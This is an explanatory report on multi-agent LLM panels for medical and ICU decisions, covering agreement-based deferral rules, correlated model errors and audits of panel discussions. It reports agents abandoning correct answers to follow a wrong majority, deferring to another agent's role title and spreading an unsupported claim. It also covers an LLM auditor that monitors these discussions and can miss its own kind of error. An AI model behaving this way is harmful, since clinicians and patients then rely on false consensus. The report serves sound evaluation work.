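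## Using agreement to decide which cases go to a clinician

Once a panel is in use, nobody has a reference answer for the current patient, but the software has each agent's vote. It could show the recommendation when the agents agree and defer the case to a clinician when they don't. This rule protects patients only if the panel's errors fall mostly in the cases where its agents disagree.

### The jury theorem

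The argument for trusting a majority dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. The theorem assumes that members of a group vote independently between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, a larger group (with an odd number of members) is more likely to reach the right decision, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

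Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time:

- all three are right: 0.8³ = 51.2%
- exactly two are right: 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%

The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases. With five agents, the figure is 94.2%.

A unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a two-to-one vote. All three agents are wrong in only 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases, so a unanimous vote is right 51.2 / (51.2 + 0.8) = 98.5% of the time. A two-to-one vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. Deferring every split vote would send 48% of cases to a clinician and leave fewer than one wrong recommendation per 100 cases.

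The theorem also implies that if each agent is right less than half the time, adding agents makes the majority less accurate. If each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Adding agents can therefore make the majority worse for one kind of patient even when the agents are right well over half the time on average, for example if every agent gives too little weight to heart failure when deciding whether to give fluid.

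*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes a family of such results, whose optimistic conclusions hold only "in suitable circumstances". Independence is the condition in doubt for language models.

### Why agents make the same mistakes

Suppose the three agents vote independently in half of the cases. In the other half, they all copy one shared answer, which is right 80% of the time. Each agent is still right 80% of the time overall.

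| | Always independent | Shared answer in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Agents are unanimous | 52% | 76% |
| Unanimous vote is right | 98.5% | 86.3% |
| Two-to-one vote is right | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that are unanimous | 8% | 68% |

With the shared answers, majority accuracy drops by about five points, but the deferral rule gets much worse. Deferring split votes catches 32% of the wrong answers, down from 92% with independent agents.

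Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they have the same gaps and misleading associations and share errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed tests in which computer science students put each question to a model 50 times. Some were graduate-level science questions with four answer options. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to one of these matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave matching answers less often but was about as accurate. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options, so a panel's software should shuffle them for each agent. These models date from 2025 and the questions were very hard, so 48% isn't an estimate for a current medical panel.

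Different models share errors too, since their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may occur because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, and because two good models will both be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Even so, replacing the agents with better models won't necessarily make their errors more independent.

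Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a mixed panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. If k is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 votes. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the models' errors were independent. In the invented example above, the correlation is 0.5, so the three agents are equivalent to 1.5 votes. The correlation for ICU decisions is unknown, but an assessor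 can calculate it from the agents' errors on the test cases.

### Measuring how well agreement detects errors

Two standard measures show whether agreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement than a randomly chosen right answer, with a tie counting as half. On a scale of 0 to 100, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

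When votes are either unanimous or split, AUROC is 50 plus half the difference between the percentage of wrong answers that come from split votes and the percentage of right answers that do. In the independent example, these percentages are 92.3% and 42.9%, so AUROC is 50 + (92.3 − 42.9) / 2 ≈ 75. With shared answers, they are 31.6% and 22.6%, and AUROC falls to 54.

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the cases the system answers (selective risk) against the share of cases it answers (coverage). To test a deferral rule based on agreement, the assessor sorts the cases from most to least agreement and lets the system answer only the top part of the list, varying the cutoff to trace the curve. If agreement is a good signal of correctness, the curve starts low and rises to the system's overall error rate at 100% coverage, whereas a useless signal gives a flat line at that rate.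 The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better.

Small panels produce coarse curves. When three agents choose among several options, their votes can split in only three ways: all the same, two the same or all different. If the hospital wants 80% coverage and the agents are unanimous in 95% of cases, the system has to choose at random which unanimous cases to send to a clinician.

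### What discussion does to the signal

The most direct evidence comes from the November 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, who recorded every vote before and after agents consulted one another. Their protocol makes nine model calls per question:

1. One call names three relevant specialist roles.
2. Three calls, one per role, analyze the question separately and cast the initial votes.
3. One call condenses the analyses into a report of three to five sentences.
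4. Three calls let each agent read the report and keep or change its answer. These are the final votes.
5. One call reads the revised positions and gives the panel's answer.

The researchers tested three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 1,272 US medical licensing questions from MedQA and 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions from VM14K. All the questions had four options. The ranges below cover the three models.

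| | MedQA, initial votes | MedQA, final votes | VM14K, initial votes | VM14K, final votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents unanimous | 56–90% | 84–97% | 41–79% | 65–95% |
| Unanimous answer right | 80–94% | 71–92% | 64–80% | 54–73% |
| Unanimous and wrong, of all questions | 5–11% | 8–24% | 15–19% | 26–30% |
| AUROC for detecting wrong answers | 67–69 | 54–57 | 62–65 | 54–56 |

Discussion made the agents unanimous more often but made their unanimous answers less reliable. AUROC fell from 62–69 to 54–57, close to chance, across both question sets. The panel's final accuracy was within 1.2 percentage points of that of a simple vote over the initial analyses.

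When the panel's final vote was unanimous, its answer was more likely to be right if the agents had also agreed at the start. On MedQA, these answers were right in 81–94% of cases when the agents had initially been unanimous, but in only 58–63% when they had initially split two to one. On the Vietnamese questions, the figures were 67–80% and 42–51%. A doctor who saw only "3 of 3 agents agree" couldn't tell whether the agents had initially been split.

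Agreement became less informative because lone dissenters usually switched to the other agents' answer, whether their own was right or wrong. In a simulation where only wrong dissenters switched, the agents became just as unanimous, but AUROC stayed at 61–68.

#### Results at 80% coverage

With Qwen3-32B, deferring 20% of the MedQA questions based on initial agreement resulted in an error rate of 10.2% on the questions the system answered. The error rate was 15.5% when deferral was based on final agreement and 16.7% without deferral.

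Each rule would defer 200 out of 1,000 questions to a clinician. Deferring by the initial votes would catch about 85 wrong answers, compared with about 43 using the final votes and 33 when choosing at random. A hospital relying on final agreement would therefore give its clinicians the same extra work for very little protection.

#### Missing votes

The researchers counted missing votes as dissent, so two votes for A and one missing vote scored the same as a two-to-one split. This is cautious, since treating the two remaining votes as unanimous would overstate the agreement. But it makes the result depend on how well software extracts the votes. The original program found no vote in up to 11.7% of the smallest model's initial analyses, although nearly all of them contained one. The researchers recovered most of these votes from the stored text. Without the recovered votes, the smallest model's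 agents would have been unanimous at the start on 46% of MedQA questions instead of 56%. AUROC would still have fallen, from 65 to 57.

#### Variations on the panel

Using three different models helped only before the discussion. On the Vietnamese questions, a mixed panel's unanimous initial answers were right 86.3% of the time, compared with 79.8% for three copies of Qwen3-32B. After the discussion, the figures were 73.5% and 72.7%. Letting the agents read one another's full analyses instead of a short report didn't prevent the loss either, and AUROC still fell from 63 to 55.

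Repeating a prompt doesn't necessarily produce useful disagreement. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a model for a quick answer to MedQA questions three times, agreement among the answers was barely better than chance at identifying wrong ones (AUROC 51–54). Shuffling the answer options raised the AUROC to 58–64, and asking for step-by-step reasoning in each run raised it to 67–71.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar decline in a system that collects eight answers to each question. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts and tries again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, AUROC was 68 for first-round agreement and 51 for final agreement. Part of this decline is due to the system's design. It stops as soon as all eight answers match, so nearly every final vote is unanimous. Nguyen and colleagues always ran one round of discussion, so their result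 doesn't have this problem.

Both studies tested models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, on exam-style questions with a single correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues also used panels of only three agents, and no clinician reviewed their questions. Neither study tested ICU treatment decisions, where agents may disagree because two treatments are acceptable. The exact AUROC values shouldn't carry over to an ICU panel, but the mechanism probably does, because agents that have read the same report no longer give independent opinions.

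### Majority strength across 34 models

A larger panel allows finer distinctions than unanimous or split. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions without images. A median of 88% of the models chose the most common answer when it was right, compared with 56% when it was wrong. The researchers then gave every model the same written report of evidence from a radiology website, and the medians rose to 97% and 59%.

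These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. The analysis left out the fifth answer option for 65 of the questions, so some majorities look weaker than they were. On the other 104 questions, which had four options, the medians without the report were 85% for right answers and 58% for wrong ones. With the report, they were 96% and 67%.

Strong majorities were still sometimes wrong. In four cases, at least 80% of the models agreed on an answer, but fewer than 40% were correct. Three of these cases occurred with the shared report. The report raised average accuracy, but on 11 questions it strengthened agreement on a wrong answer. The researchers note that many of the 34 models belong to related families, so their votes aren't 34 independent opinions.

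### Unanimous from the start and still wrong

Initial agreement is a better signal than final agreement, but it doesn't reveal errors that every agent makes in its first answer. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, all eight first answers matched on 746 MedQA questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous first answers were wrong.

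Their remedy, ProbeGuard, has the model write search queries for evidence that might support a different answer. The software retrieves matching medical texts, and the model answers eight more times with those texts in view. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0–26.5% of cases where the original unanimous answer was wrong and in 3.3–5.5% of cases where it was right.

The challenge is informative but misses most errors. At the most favorable of these rates, checking the 746 answers would flag about 27 wrong answers and 21 right ones, and miss 73 wrong ones. At the least favorable rates, it would flag 14 wrong answers and 36 right ones. ProbeGuard therefore combines the challenge with a check of whether the eight explanations support one another. The combined score ranked the unanimous answers better, with an AUROC of about 69.

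### A deferral rule for 100 ICU cases

In this example, five agents vote on a treatment for each of 100 invented ICU cases before any discussion. A recommendation counts as right if physicians graded it preferred or acceptable. If no option has a majority, a tie-breaker picks one so that every case has an answer to score.

| Initial ballots for the leading option | Cases | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
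|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 50 | 46 | 4 | 8% |
| Four | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Three | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39% |
| Two or fewer | 12 | 5 | 7 | 58% |

Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to check a recommendation and six minutes to work through a deferred case. Deciding all 100 cases without the panel would take 600 minutes.

| Rule | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Cases deferred | Doctor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
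| Answer every case | 100% | 22 of 100 (22.0%) | 0 | 200 min |
| Require three matching ballots | 88% | 15 of 88 (17.0%) | 12 | 248 min |
| Require four | 70% | 8 of 70 (11.4%) | 30 | 320 min |
| Require five | 50% | 4 of 50 (8.0%) | 50 | 400 min |

As the agreement rule gets stricter, each additional deferral prevents fewer wrong recommendations. Requiring four matching ballots instead of three defers 18 more cases and prevents seven wrong recommendations. Requiring five defers another 20 cases, which prevents four more wrong recommendations but withholds 16 right ones. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a real treatment decision outside the ICU. A higher confidence threshold made the drug recommendations more accurate but reduced coverage.

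#### Why the rule should use initial votes

Now suppose the agents discuss the cases. As in the consultation study, accuracy stays about the same, with 78 recommendations right and 22 wrong. But the agents are now unanimous in 80 cases, and they are wrong in 14 of those. To keep coverage at 70%, the system has to pick 70 of the 80 cases at random, and about 12 of its recommendations will be wrong, compared with eight when it used the initial votes.

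A sensible rule for this panel is to show a recommendation only if at least four of the five initial ballots name the same option and the final vote still supports it. If the discussion overturns a four-to-one vote, the doctor should see both results. A changed vote is itself a warning sign. Nguyen and colleagues detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 59–67 by checking only whether any agent had switched.

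The system can also skip the discussion when the initial vote is unanimous. In the same study, this kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full protocol's and reduced the average number of calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7.0.

#### Checking that deferral works

One hundred cases are too few to set the threshold. With 4 errors in 50 unanimous cases, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 19%. If it were 10%, a sample of 50 would contain 4 or fewer errors 43% of the time. If 8% of unanimous decisions were wrong, it would take roughly 650 unanimous cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%.

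Wang and colleagues build this kind of test into ProbeGuard, which accepts a threshold only if the calibration cases show that the error rate is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 15%, it answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the calibration cases. When the researchers pooled two sets of medical exam questions, no threshold passed. A hospital should therefore set the threshold using data from its own ICU patients and repeat the test when the patients or the model change.

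A low error rate among answered cases isn't enough to show that deferral is useful. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) also calls for checking whether the deferred cases contain more errors than average and whether physicians' review improves the result. In the invented example, the rule requiring four matching ballots passes the first check, since the system would have answered 14 of the 30 deferred cases (47%) wrongly, compared with 22% of all cases. The second check requires physicians to decide those 30 cases, which they may also find hard. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment in fewer than half of their decisions.

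#### Asking for a missing fact

If a panel can request missing tests, such as the leg raise in the septic-shock case, it can choose to answer, request a test or defer to a clinician.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models this choice on 50 synthetic diagnostic cases, each shown at four levels of completeness. At least two of the models disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with the full record and nothing left to reveal, Qwen asked for more information in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT.

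Asking didn't clearly improve Qwen's accuracy. The option to ask prevented some wrong diagnoses that Qwen made when it could only decide or abstain, but also some correct ones. An ICU panel should therefore have a short list of tests it may request and a time limit, after which the case goes to the doctor.

### How urgency changes the cost of deferring

The right threshold depends on what happens to the patient while the case waits. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the underlying idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who weighed the cost of an error against the cost of declining to answer. In its simplest form, the system should make a recommendation only if

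probability of being wrong < harm from deferring / harm from a wrong recommendation

For a decision about changing an antibiotic tomorrow, suppose a wrong recommendation does 10 units of harm on average, and deferring does 1 unit because it takes up a doctor's time. The highest acceptable error rate is then 1/10, or 10%. In the example of 100 cases, only unanimous votes meet this limit, with an error rate of 8%.

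Suppose a patient is in septic shock, a junior doctor is at the bedside, and the senior doctor who handles deferred cases is ten minutes away. If the delay raises the harm from deferring to 3 units, the limit becomes 30%. Cases with four matching ballots, which are wrong 20% of the time, now qualify as well, but those with three, which are wrong 39% of the time, still don't.

Deferring can still be the better choice in an urgent case. A wrong drug or a liter of unneeded fluid may do more damage to an unstable patient than to a stable one. If a wrong recommendation did 30 units of harm instead of 10, the limit would fall back to 10%. Deferring also does almost no harm if the senior doctor is already in the room. If it does 0.5 units of harm and a wrong recommendation does 10, the limit is 5%, and even unanimous votes exceed it.

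The harm figures are judgments, so clinicians should agree on them for each type of decision before testing and check whether reasonable changes to them would alter the rule. The panel's response time also matters. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, answering took a median of 72 seconds and challenging a unanimous answer took another 114. A total of about three minutes is acceptable when choosing tomorrow's antibiotic, but a doctor treating septic shock shouldn't wait for the second check.

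## Checking how the discussion changes the decision

The final vote doesn't show why the agents agree. Four of five agents may recommend vasopressin because one of them pointed out a laboratory result the others had missed, or because the others copied the most confident agent. Discussion also makes the level of agreement less useful as a warning sign. The assessor has to read the log to find out what the discussion contributed.

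### How to audit a log

1. Save each agent's first answer and reasons before it sees any other agent's output. Also save the exact text each agent received, because panels often shorten messages. In the protocol that Nguyen and colleagues tested, only the first 500 characters or so of each analysis went on to the next step, so an objection near the end could disappear without anyone rejecting it.

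2. Mark the source of every factual claim about the patient. A claim is either in the record, a reasonable inference from it, absent from it or contradicted by it. "Pressure 58 at 14:00" should point to a particular measurement. General claims, such as guideline advice, need a published source.

3. List every changed vote, and note whether the agent moved toward the reference answer and whether it moved toward the majority. If discussion corrects ten votes and spoils ten others, average accuracy stays the same, and only this list shows that 20 votes changed.

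4. Look for what was new to the agent between its two votes. It may have learned a fact from the record, noticed an error in its reasoning or simply learned what the others thought.

An agent's own explanation is weak evidence for the fourth step, because explanations often omit what influenced the answer. The assessor can get better evidence by replaying the second vote several times, showing the agent only the other ballots in some runs, only the other agents' reasons in others, and nothing new in the rest. The runs with nothing new measure how often the agent changes its vote by chance. If the ballots alone change its vote as often as the full discussion does, new evidence probably wasn't the cause.

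### MedAgentAudit

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* presents MedAgentAudit, which uses a language model to check for specific failures at fixed points in a discussion, because reading thousands of logs by hand is impractical. The researchers applied it to six panel designs, including MedAgents and MDAgents, on three sets of text questions and three sets of questions about medical images. None of the six sets tests ICU treatment decisions.

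The researchers collected 3,600 logs. GPT-5.2 labeled the problems it found in 720 of them, and two clinicians merged the labels into ten types of failure. Two clinicians then independently read 360 other logs and found no problem outside the ten types. They agreed well on which failures occurred (average kappa of 0.76).

The main audit covered 14,400 cases, with 100 questions for each combination of panel design, question set and model. An auditor agent running on Gemini 3 Flash read the discussions as they happened, without taking part. To check the auditor, the researchers drew 20 flagged and 20 unflagged steps for each type of failure, and three clinicians judged each step by majority vote.

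| Phase | Failure | Cases flagged | Flags upheld, of 20 | Failures missed in 20 unflagged steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Unsupported observation | 16.63% | 13 | 2 |
| Reading the case | Ignoring the image or other required input | 4.59% | 17 | 0 |
| Discussion | Role unsuited to the question | 22.71% | 19 | 0 |
| Discussion | Inactive specialist reasoning | 42.73% | 12 | 0 |
| Discussion | Repeating initial views | 98.42% | 17 | 2 |
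| Discussion | Unresolved conflict | 9.33% | 14 | 0 |
| Decision | Suppressed correct minority | 5.11% | 14 | 0 |
| Decision | Deference to role | 28.76% | 13 | 0 |
| Decision | Ignoring contradictory reasons | 5.48% | 17 | 1 |
| Decision | Self-contradiction between rounds | 18.53% | 16 | 1 |

A case counts as flagged if the auditor found the failure at any step. The percentages have different denominators because some designs lack the step at which a given failure could occur.

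#### Failures in reading and discussing the case

An agent whose first answer is right can still mislead the others with an unsupported observation. In one case, an agent correctly answered a question about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this false description, and the panel unanimously chose the wrong answer.

Adding up the published counts shows that these errors occurred in 29% of image cases and 5% of text cases. Among text cases, the rate was 1.1% with GPT-5.2 and 13.6% with the much smaller Qwen-3. An ICU panel reads mostly text and numbers, so the headline figure of 16.63% is a poor guide to its error rate. Even the 5% rate for text could be too low, since an ICU record is far longer than an exam question.

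Agents repeated their initial views in nearly every case that had a later discussion step. One question was whether ultrasound was better than body landmarks for guiding access to a vein in the neck. The source study found no difference in 188 patients and a benefit in the other 52, so the correct answer was "maybe". A reviewing agent kept citing the benefit in the smaller group without addressing what it meant for the whole study.

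Repetition can be harmless, because an agent that was right the first time may have nothing to add. On MedQA, where most of the panels scored above 90%, the auditor still flagged repetition in 99% of cases. A review can also be useful. In a case about inserting breathing tubes in a helicopter, the reviewing agent pointed out that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes that had gone into the esophagus.

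Inactive specialist reasoning means an agent has a specialist's title but gives a generic answer. For example, an internal medicine agent asked about a photograph of a specimen called the specimen "reddish" and "moist" but didn't assess bleeding or blood vessels. The overall rate was 43%, but it depended heavily on the system's design. HealthcareAgent had the problem in 91% of cases, and the overall rate without that system is 31%.

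#### Failures in reaching the decision

Deference to role occurs when the agent combining the answers trusts another agent's job title instead of checking the evidence. In one case about a pelvic scan, two specialist agents kept answer A, but the combining agent chose B because the agent called "Radiology" had chosen it.

Self-contradiction means that the panel changes its conclusion although the facts are the same. In one case, the combining agent treated a remaining effect on the blood as sufficient for answer A in the first round and as support for answer C in the second. The 18.53% rate applies only to cases with more than one round of decisions, and the published counts imply that these were at most about 640 of the 14,400 cases.

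It is easiest to see that a panel has overruled a correct minority when the agents vote. In one case, an agent correctly reported that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but the panel kept the answer of the two agents that had called them normal. Agents can also agree for incompatible reasons. In another case, three agents chose the same answer using lymph-node staging rules that couldn't all be right, and the combining agent dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology.

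#### Which rates are firm

The clinicians rejected 48 of the 200 flags (24%) and found 6 failures in the 200 unflagged steps. Unflagged steps greatly outnumber flagged ones for most failures, so even a low rate of missed failures can affect the estimates more than a higher rate of false alarms. The 24% rejection rate therefore doesn't mean that the true failure rates are all about a quarter lower.

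Unsupported observations show this. The auditor flagged 10.4% of steps, and clinicians upheld 13 of 20 flags but also found failures in 2 of 20 unflagged steps. The estimated true rate per step is therefore

0.104 × 13/20 + 0.896 × 2/20 = 15.7%

This is higher than the flagged rate, although more than half of the estimate depends on just two missed failures.

For inactive specialist reasoning, the error probably goes the other way. The auditor flagged 17.7% of steps, and clinicians rejected 8 of 20 flags, so about 7% of steps had a false flag. Some designs have six such steps per round. If false flags occurred independently, about 35% of cases in those designs would have at least one (1 − 0.93⁶). False flags probably cluster in some cases, which would lower this figure, but the per-case rate of 42.73% is clearly not a firm estimate.

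The rate for unsuited roles is the most reliable, since clinicians upheld 19 of the 20 flags they checked. However, 373 of the 652 flagged cases came from one set of pathology questions, for which the systems often failed to recruit a pathologist. Repetition is also clearly very common, even allowing for false flags. The rates for deference to role and suppressed minorities are less certain, because clinicians upheld only 13 and 14 of 20 flags, respectively, and often disagreed with one another about them (kappa just under 0.5 for both). With only 20 flags checked per type, even 17 upheld flags are compatible with a true share of valid flags from 62% to 97%.

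Comparisons between models also need caution, because Gemini 3 Flash was both the auditor and one of the tested models. It had the lowest rate of unsupported observations about images, 8% compared with 15% for GPT-5.2, but this may be because it missed the kinds of errors it makes itself.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* also reports that deference to role occurred in 35% of combining steps in the first round, 63% in the second and 69% in the third. This doesn't prove that longer discussions cause more deference, because panels usually continued only when the agents still disagreed, so the later rounds contain fewer and harder cases. MedAgents, for example, held only 326 extra rounds across 2,395 cases. To isolate the effect of discussion, an experiment would have to run the same cases for one, two and three rounds regardless of whether the agents agreed.

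### When agents follow the group

Evaluators don't need an automated auditor to count how often a correct minority is suppressed if the log contains the initial ballots and the case has a reference answer. In the consultation study by Nguyen and colleagues, a lone dissenter with the right answer switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59–72% of cases. Dissenters with a wrong answer switched only slightly more often, in 63–78%. When exactly one of the three agents was right at the start, the panel's final answer was wrong 65–78% of the time.

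These figures look very different from MedAgentAudit's 5.11%, mainly because the denominators differ. MedAgentAudit divides by all audited cases, including those in which every agent was right. Nguyen and colleagues divide only by cases in which a minority of agents was correct. An assessor should report both figures, since the first measures how common the failure is and the second measures how well the panel preserves a correct minority view.

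Pressure from other agents can be enough to make a model change its answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, first alone and then with a message that several other models unanimously preferred a different answer. When the group was wrong, the models gave up correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of factual questions without answer options. They mostly switched to the group's answer, so they weren't just becoming less certain and guessing. The two kinds of question differ in more than format, but the result is a reason to separately test panels whose agents write free-text treatment plans.

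*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses an even simpler test. The model sees that seven other participants all chose the same wrong letter, sees no reasons for their choice, and must reply with a single letter. This format would work well for replaying a panel's votes. For comparison, people in Solomon Asch's 1951 conformity experiments went along with a unanimous wrong group in about 32% of the critical trials.

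### Revising predictions of death in the ICU

The closest evidence from intensive care is about predicting death rather than choosing treatment. In a September 2026 preprint, which Yesil summarizes, specialist agents reviewed and revised risk scores for 1,607 encounters in each of two sets of ICU records, eICU and ICU-2012.

| | eICU | ICU-2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a revision | 84.32% | 56.44% |
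| Change in average predicted risk | +8.1 points | +5.4 points |
| Extra items of supporting evidence, compared with fixed voting | +1.26 | +0.55 |
| Change in acknowledging counterevidence, compared with fixed voting | −21.59 points | −7.47 points |

The revisions did not clearly improve accuracy. Of the 761 risk scores that crossed the threshold for predicting death, 757 rose above it, changing the prediction from survival to death. The revised answers also contained more unsupported claims. They listed more evidence overall but fewer facts against the predicted outcome.

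Raising the risk scores would be right if the first scores were too low. AUROC, one of the accuracy measures in the study, can't show whether the increase was right because it depends only on how the patients rank. Adding eight points to every patient's risk would leave AUROC unchanged while pushing many patients over the threshold. A better check is to compare predicted risks with actual death rates before and after revision.

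An assessor can test a treatment panel for a similar drift by counting how many changed votes went in each direction. For septic shock, the assessor might count how often agents moved toward or away from more fluid or stronger drugs. If the votes moved mostly in one direction, the shift needs an explanation, such as physicians having graded the first answers as too cautious. If the physicians graded those first answers as preferred, the discussion is probably the cause. A treatment panel may not drift the same way as a mortality panel, because a more pessimistic forecast could lead to either more aggressive treatment or comfort care.

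### One wrong claim in the septic-shock panel

In the running example, the woman has mild heart failure and nobody has tested whether fluid would increase her heart's output. Suppose a nurse's note from 14:10 contains the words "leg raise requested", and the intensivist agent misreads this request for the test as a positive result.

| Step | What happens | What the audit finds |
|---|---|---|
| First analyses | The intensivist agent writes that the leg-raise test was positive and votes for fluid (C) | No result in the record |
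| Initial votes | Three for vasopressin (A), one for raising norepinephrine (B), one for C | A has a majority |
| Shared report | The report describes her as "likely to respond to fluid" | The claim has lost its author and its source |
| Discussion | The nephrologist and infectious-disease agents cite the report | Two more mentions, but no new evidence |
| Objection | The cardiologist agent mentions her heart failure and asks where the test result is | No agent answers |
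| Final votes | Three for C, two for A | Two changed votes, both resting on the false claim |

The doctor sees a recommendation for more fluid, supported by three of five agents. Three agents cite evidence that the patient will respond to fluid, but all of it comes from one misread note. The error can also persist if the panel stores the report and reuses it an hour later, much as ICU-Evo kept recommending concentrated salt solutions from an old plan.

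Simple conformity doesn't explain the changed votes, because most agents initially favored A. The assessor can delete the sentence about fluid from the report and ask the two agents to vote again several times. If they return to their first choices, the false claim probably changed their votes. The intensivist's title can't explain the changes, because the shared report didn't say which agent had made the claim. If a panel's reports name each agent, the assessor can test for deference by attributing the same claim to the intensivist agent in some runs and to the pharmacist agent in others. A clear difference in how often the other agents switch would show that the title matters.

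### Changing the design

#### Independent first votes

Recording votes before discussion has the best evidence, because Nguyen and colleagues found that those votes indicated errors better than the final votes did. In the example, the first votes would show that the panel originally favored vasopressin. If the system had required four matching first votes to make a recommendation, it would have sent the case to the doctor without one.

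Independent votes don't protect against an error in the summary that all the agents read.

Two other changes to the panel did little to keep the agents' votes independent during discussion. When agents could read one another's full analyses instead of a short report, a correct lone dissenter still joined the majority in about two-thirds of cases. In a panel of three different models, most of the new agreement came from the weakest one. Discussion raised the accuracy of its votes from 47.5% to 63.1%, but its final vote added little independent support. The accuracy of the two stronger models changed by less than one percentage point.

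#### Visible dissent

The doctor should see the strongest objection as well as the vote count. In the example, one line would be enough: "Cardiologist agent: heart failure, and no leg-raise result in the record." The doctor can check this objection at the bedside in seconds.

Evidence that showing clinicians the agents' disagreements helps is still indirect. The CAMP system from *One Panel Does Not Fit All* keeps its voting records and the reasoning behind arbitrated decisions, so dissent can be reviewed. MedAgentAudit recommends showing clinicians the votes, dissenting reasons, changes between rounds and unresolved contradictions, but does not test whether this improves their decisions. Clinicians would probably not read a full transcript in an urgent case, so a trial should compare showing them a short objection with showing the vote count alone.

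#### Checks against the record

A program can verify numbers, doses and times without using another language model. It could reject any claimed test result that has no matching entry in the patient's record before the first vote becomes part of a shared report. Interpretations are harder to check, because a correctly sourced blood-pressure reading can still be a poor reason to give fluid.

MedAgentAudit supports checking the facts early, because wrong observations usually began at the first reading and often survived later discussion. It recommends correcting the facts and running the panel again instead of having agents keep discussing a false premise. This advice is sensible, but the audit observed existing systems and didn't measure how much such a check would improve them.

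An assessor can measure the benefit of the record check by planting errors. The assessor would add a false but plausible claim to one agent's analysis in each of 100 cases, run the panel with and without the check, and count how many false claims reached the final explanation and how many changed the recommendation. The test also needs cases without planted errors, because a strict check may delete true claims when the record uses an unusual abbreviation.

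#### Making agents harder to persuade

Telling agents to stand their ground can stop them from correcting mistakes. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* therefore measures two rates. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when the group is wrong, and receptivity is how often it accepts a correct answer after making a mistake. As the title indicates, the remedies for conformity it examines raise one rate while lowering the other.

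Suppose 100 agents disagree with their panels, 50 rightly and 50 wrongly, and 70% of each group switch to the panel's answer. Telling the agents to be stubborn lowers both rates to 40%. This preserves 15 correct answers but also prevents 15 corrections, so the number of correct votes stays the same.

A more promising rule would let an agent change its vote only if it named the error in its first analysis or pointed to a record entry it had overlooked. In the septic-shock example, the nephrologist and infectious-disease agents would have had to find the leg-raise result before voting for fluid. Nguyen and colleagues propose testing a similar instruction, under which agents keep a minority answer unless they find a specific error. Such a test should report both resistance and receptivity, because an agent that can't find the right entry may hold on to a wrong answer.

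## Comparing the panel with a single model

A panel is worth using only if its advice is better than a single model's, because it makes more model calls, takes longer and can fail in more ways. Many published comparisons can't show whether the panel's advice is better, because the single model had less computation or no chance to reason before answering.

### A fair comparison

The assessor should keep four things the same for the panel and the single-model baseline:

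- The model, including its version and settings. If the panel mixes models, the baseline should be whichever of them did best on a separate set of cases.
- The patient data, including anything the agents can look up during the discussion.
- The total computation. The assessor counts the tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) that the panel reads and writes, and allows the baseline as many.
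- The reference standard, the permitted options and the scoring of cases without an answer.

Suppose a five-agent panel uses 30,000 tokens per case and a single model uses 2,700 per reasoned answer. An equal-computation baseline asks the single model the same question 11 times and takes the most common answer. If the panel is no more accurate than this baseline, its roles and discussion do not improve accuracy.

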